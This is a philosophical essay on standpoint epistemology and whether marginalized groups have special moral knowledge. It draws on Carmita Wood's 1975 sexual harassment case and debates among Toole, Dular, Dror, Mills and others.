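# Standpoint epistemology and the moral knowledge of marginalized groups

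## What does standpoint epistemology claim about moral knowledge?

Defenders of standpoint epistemology, a family of views in philosophy and social theory, hold that people's position in a social hierarchy affects what they can know, and that those with little power have some advantages as knowers. Feminist theorists developed much of it in the 1970s and 1980s, largely as an account of science and social research. Applied to morality, the view is that marginalized groups know things about right and wrong that better-placed people tend to miss. A group is marginalized if a society's institutions and customs systematically deprive its members of power, resources or credibility.

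A case from the 1970s illustrates the claim. Carmita Wood worked as an administrative assistant to a professor at Cornell University. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello 2025), drawing on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account, reports that the professor would deliberately brush against her breasts while reaching for papers. According to *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, an online document collection from Alexander Street, Wood, a 44-year-old mother of four, became physically ill and resigned. The state refused her unemployment benefits. An April 1975 press release in the collection, issued by women who had organized around her case, quotes the New York State Unemployment Service as calling her reasons for leaving "personal" and "non-compelling".

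If the release is accurate, the officials ruled that the harassment and the resulting illness were not good cause for leaving a job, but did not reject her story. "Good cause" is a legal test, and an official could apply it strictly while privately thinking the professor a disgrace. Still, the two sides seem to have disagreed less about what had happened than about how much it mattered, and few people would now side with the unemployment office.

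### The three theses

Standpoint theorists usually present their view as three claims. One is the situated knowledge thesis, which says that social location shapes and limits what people know. A social location is a person's place in a society's hierarchies, such as those of class, race, gender and disability. Wylie (2003), in the often-cited *Why Standpoint Matters*, applies the thesis to tacit know-how as well as explicit belief, and also to people's ideas of what counts as knowledge. Toole (2019), in *From Standpoint Epistemology to Epistemic Oppression*, states it more exactly, saying that for certain propositions, whether a person is in a position to know them depends on some social facts about her that are not themselves matters of evidence, justification or reliability. Because this definition covers only certain propositions, it does not imply that a person's grasp of arithmetic depends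 on her class.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* illustrates the idea with an example from the philosopher Terri Elliot. One person approaches a building and sees the entrance, while another, who uses a wheelchair, sees many stairs and no ramp. Social locations need not match the usual demographic categories. *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory* (Milanovich 2025) mentions night workers, who learn things about a city that day workers have no occasion to find out, such as what is open at midnight.

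The epistemic advantage thesis is the further claim that marginalized people tend to be better placed to know certain things. Wylie calls it the inversion thesis, because people whom others dismiss as uneducated or unreliable may know more about some matters than those who dismiss them. The thesis describes a tendency, so one badly mistaken poor person, or one perceptive rich one, does not refute it. It is also limited to certain kinds of knowledge. Wylie takes from the philosopher Uma Narayan the point that oppression often consists partly in keeping people from education, so oppressed people may lack a worked-out account of where their oppression came from. For example, workers in a factory on the Mexican border know intimately how their managers squeeze work out of them, but they may know little about the movements of capital that brought the factory there from West Virginia.

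The remaining claim, the achievement thesis, is that people have to work for a standpoint and don't gain one just by having a social location, as everyone does. In this literature, a standpoint is a critical understanding of a social hierarchy, which people reach by reflecting, usually with others, on life at a given social location. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, contrasts noticing sexism, which a woman's position may make easy, with grasping how sexism affects the way colleagues receive her testimony or the research questions she thinks to ask. This work is usually called consciousness-raising, in which people compare experiences and look for a common cause.

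According to Blakemore on History.com, Wood had no legal definition to appeal to and no short term for what she had suffered when she approached Lin Farley, an activist who had learned that such treatment was widespread at Cornell. On May 4, 1975, Farley opened a public meeting in Ithaca at which women talked about sexual harassment at work. In the transcript, Alexander Street's *Speak-Out* (1975), she called it the first such gathering that she or anyone else knew of. Women there could recognize and name as a pattern what an office could file as one woman's personal reason for quitting. Wood (1975) wrote in *Woman Alone* that even with supporters and two witnesses she was still alone, and full of fear and self-doubt.

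But location can have effects without any standpoint, and Wylie gives an example from archaeology. Research on gender in the ancient past grew quickly when women first made up more than a fifth of a cohort entering the field, and women did most of it. Yet nearly half of those who attended the first conference on the subject, in 1989, disavowed any tie to feminism. They asked new questions because they did not fit their discipline's assumptions about men and women, and many of them had no theory of why. Toole therefore proposes using "epistemic advantage" for what a location offers and "epistemic privilege" for what a standpoint adds. Other authors use the two terms interchangeably, which causes some of the confusion in the debate.

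Standpoint theorists reject the view that oppression brings knowledge automatically, though critics often attribute it to them. Wylie lists this rejection among the few points on which everyone in the field agrees, and doubts that anyone who advanced standpoint theory as a theory of knowledge ever held the view. Tilton (2024) argues in *That's Above My Paygrade* that the view is implausible on its face, leaves the link between marginalization and knowledge unexplained, and cannot account for marginalized people who sincerely accept the ideology that oppresses them.

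The achievement thesis lets standpoint theorists avoid that error, but it raises the question of who decides that somebody has achieved a standpoint. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright suspects, in 2024 work that Milanovich describes and criticizes, that in practice a person achieves one by coming to agree with people who hold humanities doctorates. He would drop the requirement and define a group's standpoint on a question as whatever view would win a majority vote among the marginalized people the question affects. Milanovich replies that a vote records what people believe but leaves out the criticism of those beliefs, which was the point of having a standpoint. On Bright's account, a good opinion poll of a marginalized group comes close to measuring its standpoint, while on the classical account it measures only what people in that social position happen to think. Deferring to academics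 and accepting uncriticized beliefs are both real dangers, and neither side has a procedure that avoids both.

### Where the idea comes from

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to Hegel, who thought one could understand the relation between master and slave better from the slave's side. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, and later the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, turned this into a thesis about class. Workers produce capital and owners control it, and Lukács argued in the 1920s that the workers' position gave a better starting point for understanding capitalism. In 1903, the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois had described what he called double consciousness, the "sense of always looking at one's self through the eyes of others" (quoted in Walter and Mossner 2026, *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*). Black Americans had their own view of the world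 but also had to know how white Americans saw it, and saw them, while white Americans were under no such pressure to know how Black Americans saw things.

In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock adapted the Marxist argument to women. Marx thought that the work people do limits what they understand. Hartsock argued that the division of labour between men and women, particularly the unpaid work of cleaning, cooking and raising children, should have the same effect. Her early version relied on psychoanalysis to explain how boys and girls come to think differently. That explanation ran into a problem in 1986, when the philosopher Sandra Harding pointed out that the traits some feminists called distinctive of women closely resembled those that advocates of a pan-African world view called typical of Africans, both men and women. This suggests that the resemblance comes from being subordinate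 rather than from being female. Harding kept the structural part of the argument and turned it into a rule of method, which says that research should start from the lives of women and other marginalized people because this will give a less distorted account of everyone's life, including men's.

The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins added another of the idea's standard figures, the outsider within. Her examples were Black women who cleaned and cooked in white households and Black women in university departments, who belong to an institution enough to learn its habits but not enough to take them for granted. Toole's *Demarginalizing Standpoint Epistemology* describes how the field moved from a gendered version of Marx to the study of many kinds of unequal power, including those based on race and sexuality. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post, credits the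 philosopher Charles Mills, who belongs to this later phase, with the argument that oppressed people have more informative experiences of oppression.

### Knowing the facts, knowing what it is like, knowing that it is wrong

Most of this history concerns knowledge of how societies work. Wylie's main illustration is a fictional housecleaner, Blanche, the heroine of Barbara Neely's murder mystery *Blanche on the Lam*. The rich white family that employs her presume that she is stupid and talk in front of her as if she were not there. She also learns about them by cleaning up their messes and emptying their rubbish, and she fills the gaps by asking a friend who knows what other domestic workers know. She comes to understand the murder better than the family's own circle or the investigators do. But her advantage is in knowing who did what and why, not in knowing that murder is wrong, which nobody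 disputes.

Moral cases combine several things that a marginalized person may know. Wood knew facts that bear on a moral question: what the professor did, how often, and what it did to her health. She also knew what the experience was like. And she knew, or came to know, that it was wrong, and wrong enough that nobody should have to put up with it to keep a job. Only knowledge that something is wrong, or of how wrong it is, is moral knowledge in the strict sense. A personnel officer with a complete file may know all the facts and still think the matter trivial, and a woman who goes through the same thing may know exactly what it is like but mistakenly believe she brought it on herself.

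Facts and experience both count as moral evidence, meaning anything that should change how likely we think a moral judgment is to be correct. Philosophers disagree about how closely the experience of oppression is tied to what makes it wrong. Lidal Dror, whom Vanello quotes, holds that oppression is wrong largely because of objective features of how people are treated, such as unequal treatment or restricted freedom, which an outsider can in principle establish. Vanello answers that part of the wrong is the pain of having to understand one's own life as the life of someone to whom this was done, and that a person who has had to do this understands something about the wrong itself, beyond her own feelings. He asks why nobody would replace a Holocaust survivor's testimony with a historian's lecture, even though the historian may know more about how the Holocaust came about. He does not conclude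 that victims are better knowers overall.

The two positions are closer than they look. Dror's is more convincing about whether an act is wrong, since a rule that pays women less for the same work is unjust regardless of how anyone feels about it. Vanello's is more convincing about how wrong an act is, which the officials in Wood's case seem to have misjudged.

The Cardiff post's list of what the epistemic advantage covers is similarly mixed. It includes knowledge of what oppression is like, what causes it and how to resist it, none of which is moral knowledge in the strict sense. It also includes knowledge of whether a given act is an instance of oppression, which comes much closer. For example, evidence that marginalized people know more about the causes of poverty would not by itself show that they judge better what the rich owe the poor.

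### The narrow and the broad moral claim

Even in the strict sense, the claim to moral knowledge has a narrow and a broad version. On the narrow version, marginalized people tend to know more about the wrongs of their own oppression; on the broad version, they tend to have an advantage in moral knowledge overall. Walter and Mossner mention both and name Nicole Dular as a defender of the broad one. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, discusses a "Moral Epistemic Privilege thesis", on which people can draw some moral advantage from powerlessness or marginalization. This wording fits either version, but the argument for the thesis, that members of a marginalized group have greater expertise about their experiences as members of that group, supports only the narrow one.

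According to the narrow claim, Wood was probably a better judge of sexual harassment than the officials who turned her down. The broad claim adds that she was probably also a better judge of other moral questions, such as how harshly to punish thieves or when a promise may be broken. Experience of a particular wrong can support the narrow claim. A defender of the broad claim has to identify something that helps people judge many different moral subjects, such as a habit of noticing who bears the burdens of an arrangement, and show that marginalized people are more likely to have it.

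### Unfairness and lost evidence

It matters which claim is true whenever someone decides whose judgment will count. Epistocracy is a political system that gives more power to citizens judged more competent, typically by a competence test (an exam or credential). One objection to it, the demographic objection, is that those who pass may share biases that cancel the benefit of their knowledge. AI companies face the same question when they choose annotators, the people whose judgments they use to train and evaluate their systems.

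People may object to such selection for either of two reasons. One is that exclusion is unfair. It wrongs people "in their capacity as knowers", in Fricker's phrase, which Walter and Mossner quote. A person can be wronged in this way even if her opinion would have changed nothing. The other reason is that exclusion loses evidence, so those who remain are more likely to reach a false conclusion. Toole raises this concern in her 2019 article, where she writes that if epistemology aims to bring us closer to truth, we ought to investigate any practice that threatens that aim.

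Excluding people can insult them and leave others without their knowledge. These problems often occur together, but one can occur without the other. Suppose a city surveys its residents about policing at carelessly chosen hours and reaches nobody who works nights. It has insulted no one on purpose, but it has missed whatever night workers know about the police. Now suppose a council shuts out a group whose members think exactly as the councillors do, for the same reasons. The members have every right to be angry, even though the council would have learned nothing new from them.

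People can object that excluding a group is unfair, or that it loses evidence, without showing that the group judges better than anyone else. The objection about evidence does require showing that the group's judgments would have added something. Jeong (2024), writing about science, distinguishes two ways in which including subordinated people might improve inquiry. They may add to the variety of ideas and approaches, or subjugation itself may have made them more capable inquirers. The epistemic advantage thesis is a claim of the second kind. Excluding a group with no advantage at all could still lose evidence, provided its members know different things, or make different mistakes, from the people who remain.

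## How could being marginalized give people moral knowledge?

Low pay, contempt and fear don't obviously improve people's thinking, so anyone who claims that subjugation can improve judgment has to explain how. Earlier writers had defended the epistemic advantage thesis for knowledge of sexism and classism, and for fields such as sociology and economics. In *Standpoint Moral Epistemology*, Dular (2023) argues for it in ethics. She claims that marginalized people are more likely to have four things needed for moral knowledge: access to evidence, skill in telling morally relevant considerations from irrelevant ones, a sense of how much each consideration weighs, and a grasp of the relevant concepts.

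Toole draws a simpler division from the philosophical debate about disagreement. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. How much confidence each should lose depends on whether they are epistemic peers, meaning people equally likely to be right about such things. On the account Toole adopts, peers have equally good evidence and are equally competent at drawing conclusions from it. So one person can have an advantage over another because she has more evidence (evidential superiority) or because she handles it better (cognitive superiority). Dular's point about access to evidence concerns evidential superiority, and her other three concern cognitive superiority.

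Toole takes the idea of competence from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who also requires peers to be equally intelligent and fair-minded. Toole leaves those conditions out because she is unsure what Lackey means by them. The omission matters little for a question about how an office works. On a moral question, though, people who have all the evidence and reason well can still go wrong by favouring their own side, so an account of moral advantage needs to address fairness too.

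New York State refused unemployment benefits to Carmita Wood, a Cornell administrative assistant. Her case is a good test of the proposed routes because each seems to have played some part in what happened to her. Most philosophers know the story from Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which relies on *In Our Time*, a 1999 memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller.

### More evidence, and more reason to look for it

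On the evidential route, experience gives people knowledge of the facts that a moral verdict depends on. According to the website Broadly, Wood's boss put his hand under her shirt, trapped her in an elevator for a kiss, and pinned her to her desk with his body. Wood knew about all of these incidents, whereas a colleague might have seen only one, which would be easy to explain away.

But she knew only her own case. Lin Farley, the activist who took it up, had already heard about others. She had asked the students in her course on women and work about their jobs, and as she recalled in The Day's *Who coined the term 'sexual harassment'?*, every one of them had quit or lost a job after turning down a boss. At the speak-out in May 1975, according to History News Network, women talked about professors, restaurant guests, factory workers and executives, and about coworkers who looked the other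 way. One badly behaved professor could not explain what happened in so many workplaces. Cardiff University lists access to networks of this kind, in which oppressed people learn from one another, as a separate source of epistemic advantage. Women with nothing to report had less reason to take the course or attend the speak-out, so the accounts showed that the treatment was widespread but not how common it was.

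Patricia Hill Collins's "outsider within" gets another kind of evidence by comparing two worlds. Even Love of All Wisdom's *Being Marginalized Doesn't Make You Smarter* (2026), a sceptical blog post, calls Collins's 1986 article on the subject probably standpoint theory's best moment. Collins pointed out that white men, who made most of the generalizations in sociology at the time, missed things that were clearer to Black women. One of her examples concerns the family. A sociologist who took the split between public work and private home for granted would miss how differently it shaped different households, which a woman who worked in somebody else's home could hardly overlook.

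This advantage depends on being partly included. *Beyond hegemonic orders and 'happy objects'*, a study of women's leadership in the global south, warns against treating Collins's idea as a description of all women. The idea does not describe all marginalized people either. A housecleaner sees how a rich family lives, but a man whom no one will hire or rent to sees very little of it, although he is worse off. People who are excluded enough cannot observe the privileged from inside, so this kind of evidence does not simply increase with oppression.

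Marginalized people may also pay closer attention to what happens around them. A secretary has to know her boss's mood, while he can get by without knowing hers. The philosopher José Medina argues that oppressed people often have to protect themselves by anticipating what others will do, and that this makes them more curious and open-minded. Wood worked out where she was at risk, which her boss had no need to do. In Brownmiller's account, she started taking the stairs in the laboratory building after he kissed her in an elevator.

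However, marginalized people try to understand powerful people mainly to predict what they will do. A hostage may become an expert on her captor's temper without learning anything new about ethics. Her ability to predict him leads to moral knowledge only if she goes on to ask whether she should have had to live like that. Someone who depends on her boss for her income may have good reason to put that question off.

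### Sorting and weighing

Someone with plenty of evidence may not know which parts of it matter. Toole imagines a contractor without disabilities who has to redesign a city block so that disabled people can use it. He can measure everything on the block and still not know which measurements determine whether the street is usable. Someone who has tried to get down such a street in a wheelchair probably knows. In moral cases, a person similarly picks out, from many facts, the ones that count for or against an action.

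Her experience may prepare her for only part of the job. Wheelchair users need lowered kerbs, but many blind people rely on the edge of the kerb to detect where the pavement ends. Someone with one disability may be no better than the contractor at noticing what matters to people with another.

Wood's case is a difficulty for the view that victims classify their experiences well on their own. Brownmiller writes that when a claims investigator asked Wood why she had left her job after eight years, Wood was ashamed and did not know how to describe what had happened, so she said her reasons were personal. If that is right, Wood called her reasons "personal" before the state used the same word to deny her claim. The word put her boss's conduct in the same category as a marriage or a wish to live nearer one's parents, which an unemployment office can reasonably treat as none of its business. Wood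 had the evidence, but she classified it much as the officials did. She classified it better later, when she and other women saw that a man who controls a woman's job is not making a purely personal approach to her.

Weighing means judging how much a consideration counts once everyone agrees that it counts for something. Experiencing a harm gives people a better idea of how bad it is. People who have never had to fear going to work may agree that such fear is unpleasant and still give it far too little weight. This was probably a large part of what went wrong in Wood's claim, since the officials called her reasons "non-compelling".

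*Shroud waving self-determination*, a study of mistreatment in childbirth in the Netherlands, argues that obstetric professionals fail to see the harm they do because of the moral outlook from which they work. A doctor may be unable to understand why a mother would take any unnecessary risk with the foetus. A woman on whom staff have forced a procedure during labour knows something about the harm that must be weighed against that risk, and the doctor may never have thought much about it.

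However, the argument from acquaintance also applies to the doctor. He may have seen babies die, which most of his patients have not, and that experience is relevant to judging the risk. He and his patient may weigh the harms differently, but their disagreement alone does not show who is right. Experience of a harm gives someone a clear advantage when those who disagree have no experience of a comparable harm on the other side. Wood was in roughly that situation, since the officials had only the cost of a claim to weigh against what had happened to her. In the delivery room, doctor and patient each know a harm that the other may underrate, and the best judge might be a midwife who has seen both.

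### How a concept was made

Wood also had no word for what her boss was doing to her. Fricker uses her case to explain what she calls hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of part of their own experience because people like them have had too little part in shaping the concepts everybody uses. She points out that neither Wood nor her boss had the concept of sexual harassment, but only Wood was worse off for it. Her boss did not need to understand what he was doing, and he had some reason to prefer that nobody understood it.

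Brownmiller describes how the women planning the speak-out looked for a name. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but wanted a term that covered a range of persistent behaviour, some of it subtle. Somebody suggested "harassment", and they agreed at once. Other accounts differ on the details. Time dates "sexual harassment" to 1975 and credits a group of women at Cornell, while the University of Edinburgh's *Sexual harassment* traces it to discussions that Farley held at Cornell in 1974. The organizers' press release of April 3, 1975 contains one of the earliest printed uses, but its title is *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné 1975), so the women may have agreed on the term less quickly than Brownmiller's informants remembered.

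The women gained a way of seeing a remark, a touch and a kiss as instances of the same thing. In a 1978 book, which the University of Edinburgh quotes, Farley defined sexual harassment as unsolicited behaviour by men that "asserts a woman's sex role over her function as a worker". She thereby identified what the acts have in common and hinted at why they are wrong, since the employer treats a woman who came to do a job as something other than a worker. Anyone who accepts this definition will find it hard to put the matter down to personal reasons. The courts soon took a similar view. Valley News names two cases from the late 1970s, *Williams v. Saxbe* and *Barnes v. Costle*, which established that sexual harassment was sex discrimination under the Civil Rights Act. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon later called this "the first law written by women about our own condition".

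Women may have known something about harassment before they had a name for it. *Standpoint Know-How*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that much of what people learn from a standpoint is a skill of recognition, like a doctor's ability to spot an illness. People can have such a skill without being able to explain it, so we should not automatically disbelieve a woman who says that a remark was harassment but cannot say why.

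According to the abstract, such recognition is objective, just as there is a fact about whether a bird is a blue tit. But an unsure birdwatcher can check the bird against features that everyone accepts, while someone who thinks she has recognized an insult often has nothing to check it against except the agreement of people who learned to see such things as she did. A group could in principle train itself to see insults that aren't there. Partial checks exist. A woman who recognizes harassment will expect to suffer for refusing, and Farley's students, who had lost their jobs over refusals, could confirm this. That is evidence about the facts, but it helps less in judging how serious a doubtful remark was.

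Marginalized people do not always develop the better concepts, either. Responding to Arlene Lo's work on abused children, Bartlett (2022), in *Children and Marginalization*, concedes that it is hard to imagine a privileged majority having concepts for a minority's experience that the minority itself lacks, but he treats children as an exception. They are a marginalized minority, yet adults understand much about their lives that they do not. An abused child may know exactly what an adult did to her without knowing that it was abuse. *Do We Still Need Experts?* raises the possibility that, among adults too, people with specialized interpretive tools could sometimes correct the testimony of those who suffer a harm. It also notes that doctors have misdiagnosed women and members of minorities because they did not believe what these patients said.

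Wood's case falls somewhere between these. She contributed her experience, and Farley and her colleagues, who worked at the university and had learned the methods of the women's movement, contributed training, contacts and time. All of them were women, but they were not equally marginalized, and those who named the experience were not the least powerful among them.

### What emotions contribute

Several philosophers think that moral knowledge can come partly from feelings themselves, as well as from the reasoning about experience described so far. Alison Jaggar wrote in 1989 about "outlaw emotions", feelings that conflict with those a person is conventionally expected to have. As Walter and Mossner explain the idea, a woman may believe that she ought to be flattered by a sexist compliment and still feel uneasy about it. Her belief comes from the society that produced the compliment. Her unease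 is a sign that something is wrong with the belief, and it gives her a reason to find out what.

In a 1988 essay about what outsiders miss, Uma Narayan compared how a bystander and the target respond to a racist insult. The bystander may well be angry. The target may feel anger too, but also humiliation, shame at being unable to retaliate, rage at the history behind the remark and solidarity with others who have endured the same thing. Narayan thought that this mix of responses contained knowledge of what the insult had done, and that a sympathetic bystander could easily feel the anger without the rest.

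This route leads more directly to a moral judgment than the others proposed. Someone can know every fact about Wood's treatment without drawing any conclusion, but anyone who is indignant about it already sees it as wrong. Walter and Mossner say that outlaw emotions give a person an immediate justification for an evaluative belief. They defend a weak and a strong version of this affective advantage. In the weak version, feelings make it easier to learn things that a person could also work out dispassionately. The strong version holds that some of the knowledge cannot be fully gained without the feeling. If the strong version is right, or if Vanello is right that being wronged gives a person a special understanding of the wrong, outsiders may never gain all of this knowledge.

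People's feelings are not always right. Wood felt fear and self-doubt, and by Brownmiller's account she felt ashamed. Her shame implied that she had done something disgraceful, which was false, and it was part of the reason she told the investigator so little. Walter and Mossner allow for this by counting an emotion as a useful outlaw emotion only if it is fitting, meaning that the situation calls for it. But then people have to know that a feeling is fitting before they can rely on it. Suppose a man sincerely believes in equality but feels uneasy whenever he takes orders from a woman. His feeling also conflicts with his belief and persists, but his belief is correct.

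So a stubborn feeling is a good reason to investigate, but it usually isn't enough to settle the matter. Wood's unease was right and her shame was wrong, and she seems to have learned this by talking to other women. One woman's shame may well come from something she did, but it is hard to believe that a roomful of women from different workplaces had all brought the same thing on themselves.

### How dominance keeps people ignorant

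An advantage can also come from other people's errors. In a 2007 essay, Charles Mills used the term "white ignorance" for the false beliefs and gaps in knowledge that racism or white domination helps to cause. He did not think that all white people have it or that only white people do, and he thought that one could describe male ignorance in the same way. He also meant the term to include moral ignorance, so a person with white ignorance may know too little about slavery or colonial rule, and may also think it less wrong than it was.

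Mills wanted to explain why such ignorance lasts even when the truth is easy to find. People notice what their concepts prepare them for, so someone who has learned to think of a people as savages will see savagery in whatever those people do. Societies remember selectively, through their textbooks and monuments. People also decide whose word to accept. Before the Civil War, many American states did not let Black people testify against white people in court, so a white juror could listen conscientiously to every witness and never hear from a Black victim. These mechanisms persist because those who benefit from an arrangement have little to gain by examining it. David Kinney and Liam Kofi Bright have built a formal model in which risk-averse members of an elite can rationally turn down free information about their privileges.

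The same description fits much of what happened to Wood. The law had no category for her complaint because the people who wrote the law had rarely needed one. An official who underestimated the harm to her lost nothing by being wrong and had no occasion to find out. In the stories women told at the speak-out, the coworkers who looked away also had an interest in not knowing.

Mills's account supports a relative advantage even if oppression teaches people nothing. If two people start with equally good judgment and one of them acquires a distortion, the other is now the better judge. But the explanation is easy to abuse, because a group can have other reasons for holding a belief that suits it. The officials may have applied a strict rule about good cause that they would also have applied to a man. Anyone who accuses them of ignorance in Mills's sense has to show that women's lower position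 helped to produce the rule or the ruling. In this case, the law changed quickly once women described the problem, which suggests that the obstacle had been more a failure to see the problem than a reasoned judgment that it was trivial.

### From one's own oppression to morality in general

This is fairly good support for the narrow moral claim, but Dular also defends the broad one. She connects marginalization with morality in general by drawing on feminist ethics and on non-ideal ethics, which starts from the injustices of the actual world rather than from how equals would live in a just one. On that approach, a great many moral questions involve unequal power, so the narrow and broad claims are closer than they look. But some moral questions do not involve unequal power, such as whether to keep an inconvenient promise to a friend or what people owe to animals.

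The evidential route does not give anyone knowledge that broad. Wood's evidence was about her boss and, later, other women's bosses. An outsider within learns more widely. A housecleaner, for example, also sees how her employers treat their children and one another, and she may become a shrewd judge of wrongs done to others. But she sees these things because of her job, and another marginalized person would see different things. Similarly, the motive to watch powerful people carefully extends only to those one has to watch.

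A concept like harassment is useful well beyond the case that prompted it, and people now apply it to the treatment of racial minorities and old people. But once the women at Cornell had published the concept, a male judge could use it as well as they could. The people who create a concept have a head start in using it, but the more widely it applies, the more reason everyone else has to learn it.

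Weighing is more promising. A person who knows from experience what it is like to depend on someone who mistreats her should be able to give that harm its proper weight in other people's lives too. Wood might well have judged better than most people how a nursing home treats its residents, who also rely on staff they dare not annoy. Her advantage would then extend beyond her own oppression, but only to harms that resemble it. This would fit the discussion in *Moral Expertise, Marginalisation, & Deference* (Boey 2022), which connects moral expertise with experience and treats it as something a person may have in one sub-domain of morality.

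To establish the broad claim, a defender needs traits that help with any moral question. Dular's skill in sorting could be one, if people who have often seen others dismiss their concerns as irrelevant become suspicious of such dismissals in general. Medina's curiosity, humility and open-mindedness would also qualify, as would the empathy that Mossner (2025), in *Epistemic and Affective Advantages of Being Oppressed*, thinks oppressed people can develop because they feel a wider range of emotions connected with oppression, and feel them more intensely. Empathy and humility would also supply some of the fair-mindedness that Toole's account leaves out.

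The case for these routes is the weakest. Nobody doubts that Wood knew more than the officials about what went on in her office, but the claim that subjugation makes people more humble or empathetic is a causal claim about character, and it is equally plausible that subjugation makes them bitter or too tired to care. Skills of recognition also may not carry over to new subjects, just as being able to spot a tumour doesn't make a doctor good at telling trees apart. And most people are marginalized in some respects and not in others. A poor white man may have learned a great deal about class from his position and still have as much white ignorance as other white people, so any overall advantage he has depends on which questions come up.

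Together, the routes support a claim between the narrow and the broad one. Marginalized people probably tend to judge better on questions about power, dependence and burdens that others overlook, including many in which they are not the victims. These questions make up a large part of morality, larger than critics of standpoint theory usually allow. Whether Wood was also a better judge than the officials of how harshly to punish a thief depends on how her experience had shaped her character, and no one can find that out by reflecting on what being marginalized is like.

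## Can people outside a marginalized group come to know the same things?

Marginalized people can pass on at least some of what they know, as the women at Cornell did with the concept of sexual harassment. Whether they can pass on all of it depends on what kind of advantage they have. The philosopher Lidal Dror distinguishes a contingent advantage, which comes from people's circumstances and which others could acquire, from an advantage in principle, which no outsider could acquire with any amount of effort. People who live beside a river usually know more than others about how it floods, but their advantage is contingent, since an outsider could study the records or move there.

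Dror thinks oppressed people's advantage is almost entirely contingent. They tend to have more relevant experience and more reason to learn from it. In passages that Walter and Mossner quote, he argues that outsiders can gain both the experience and the motivation, for instance by joining a picket line or volunteering with an organization that helps vulnerable women. According to Walter and Mossner, he considers social scientists and historians the best placed of all, because they can do systematic research without the misleading experiences and false beliefs that oppression can produce in its victims.

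### The expert who has never been oppressed

Dror argues that what makes oppression wrong is largely objective, so outsiders can come to know it. He supports this by adapting a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every scientific fact about colour vision but has never seen red, and argued that she would learn something on first seeing it. Dror imagines Jane, a white activist who has learned everything about the oppression of Black Americans that a person can learn without being Black. Larson (2026) retells the case in *Can Allies Achieve Standpoints?* and gives Jane a Black colleague, Chloe, who is her equal in every other respect. Dror grants that Jane does not know how it feels to be oppressed as a Black person, but he denies that she therefore understands less well how racism works in the United States. He thinks her grasp of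 the subject would not improve much if only her social location changed.

That seems right about how racism works. A historian of housing policy can explain how lenders refused mortgages without having been refused one. It is less obvious that Jane would judge equally well how bad the refusals were, and the thought experiment doesn't test this. Jane is also hypothetical, which is enough for Dror to show what is possible, but an actual white expert will have read some of the relevant books and missed others, and may not know which she has missed.

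Dror allows one exception, which he calls the negative affect advantage. Some claims about oppression are true partly because of how people feel, and those people are better placed to know whether something hurts them. If a joke is objectionable partly because it humiliates people, they will know about the humiliation before anyone else does. But Dror thinks the moral claim depends on whether they are hurt, and perhaps how much, rather than on exactly what the hurt feels like. On his view, they lose the advantage once they tell others how they feel, because everyone then has the same evidence. Vanello objects that this view may reduce them to something like smoke alarms, which reliably go off when something is wrong but don't understand it.

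### Training and listening

Outsiders need some way to acquire the knowledge, and Toole compares consciousness-raising to professional training. Suppose a doctor and a patient both read in the patient's file that he has anxiety, a fast heartbeat and a flushed face. The patient thinks he is having panic attacks, while the doctor infers high blood pressure. Her training has given her more precise concepts and better habits of inference, and Toole thinks consciousness-raising does the same for social life. A person who has learned the concept of colorism, the better treatment of lighter-skinned people, will notice that light-skinned Black actresses get more roles and magazine covers than dark-skinned ones, and a white reader can learn to notice this too.

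Toole concludes that being marginalized is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a standpoint. Being marginalized may be necessary for some of the advantages of a social location, since outsiders may never experience oppression themselves. But they can get evidence of it from testimony or observation.

The comparison with medicine is weaker in two respects. Medical schools test their students, whereas Toole admits that it is difficult to identify who has achieved a standpoint. Also, in the groups where consciousness-raising began, women compared their own experiences. A man who joined one could have followed the discussion and asked useful questions, but he would have had little experience of his own to add.

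Larson describes how this learning might happen in conversation. He counts someone as an ally of a marginalized group if she is privileged in the respect in which its members are oppressed, is aware of their oppression, talks with and listens to some of them, and for these reasons acts to improve their position. He takes his idea of listening from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which the listener takes an active part. A listener who looks sad or gasps at the right moment affects what the speaker goes on to tell, and even what the speaker comes to understand about her own life, so the two partly construct the story together. The listener can then gain what Lackey calls secondhand moral knowledge, which Larson says has the same content as the speaker's firsthand knowledge and differs only in form. Similarly, a driver who hears that a bridge has collapsed knows the same thing as the person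 who saw it fall.

Larson argues that an ally with this knowledge can criticize society as well as an oppressed person can, so there is no good reason to deny that she has a standpoint. His argument depends partly on his definition of an ally, which counts only people who already have the awareness and do the listening. He shows that an outsider who did all this could have a standpoint, but not how many outsiders do. He also grants that if Jane and Chloe drew up conflicting plans for improving the position of Black Americans, Chloe's experience might have shaped her plan, and she might then have an advantage over Jane. This is a larger concession than he seems to notice, because deciding what to do about an injustice is a large part of what people want moral knowledge for.

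### The argument that outsiders cannot know

Some people think outsiders face a much harder limit. Tilton gives the example of the philosopher Kate Manne, whose book on misogyny sets out to explain how societies keep all women in their place but concentrates on straight, white women. Manne explained that her privileged position limited her, and that she would inevitably make a mess of it if she tried to go further. Tilton calls the view behind such remarks the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. According to this thesis, people in dominant positions cannot escape their ignorance about the oppression of others, even on important matters.

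Few standpoint theorists defend the thesis outright, but Tilton shows that it follows from two premises that many of them find attractive:

1. Only people in a marginalized social position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face strong, substantive limits on what they can know.

The first premise, which the philosopher Sharon Crasnow states explicitly, gives marginalization a special role without making knowledge automatic. The second premise gives people a reason to care about standpoints, since there would be little point in struggling for one if everyone could learn the same things more easily.

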